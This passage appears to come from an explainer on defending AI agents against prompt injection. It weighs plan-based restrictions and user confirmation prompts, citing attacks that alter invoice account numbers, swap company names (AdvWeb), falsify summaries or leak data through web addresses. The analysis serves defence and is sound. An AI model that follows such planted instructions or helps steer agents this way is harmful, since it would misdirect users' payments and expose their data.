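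The attacker can still try to change the values. If the user asks to buy Microsoft shares, the company's name comes from the request, so the page can't change it. If the user asks the agent to pay an invoice, the account number has to come from the invoice, so an attacker who controls the invoice can change it. A rule could forbid payments to account numbers from untrusted documents, but it would also block genuine payments unless the user approved them. An injection can also make a summary false without any forbidden tool call.

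The main drawback is that the agent can't freely change its plan in response to what it reads. A plan works well for sending a named file to a known colleague, but badly for tasks where each step depends on what the previous one turned up, such as fixing a bug, navigating an unfamiliar website or carrying out the items on a to-do list. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* adds that such defences, which restrict the system around the model, often take a lot of engineering and may not transfer from one environment to another.

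### Asking the user to confirm

Asking for confirmation lets a person review an agent's most serious actions while keeping the agent flexible. OpenAI designed its agents to ask before certain steps, such as completing a purchase or sending an email, and advises users to check both the action and the information it would share. An attack then has to fool the user as well as the agent. For example, a user who asked for an out-of-office reply would probably notice if the agent was about to send a resignation letter instead.

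Small changes, such as AdvWeb's swap of one company's name for another, are harder to spot. Asking the user to confirm the action helps in such cases only if the request displays the name and the user reads it. The developer also has to know in advance which actions are dangerous. An agent might leak data by opening a web address that contains it, and few users would want to approve every page an agent visits.

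OpenAI recommends two other precautions that limit what an attack can achieve. Users can keep the agent logged out of sites the task doesn't require, so an attacker can't use those accounts. They can also give narrow instructions, because a planted email can more easily steer an agent that has been told to handle the inbox however it sees fit.

Each confirmation request takes time to answer, and people who see many may start approving them without reading. Requests are also useless if nobody is there to answer. An agent that works overnight must either wait until morning before taking any sensitive action or take some without approval.
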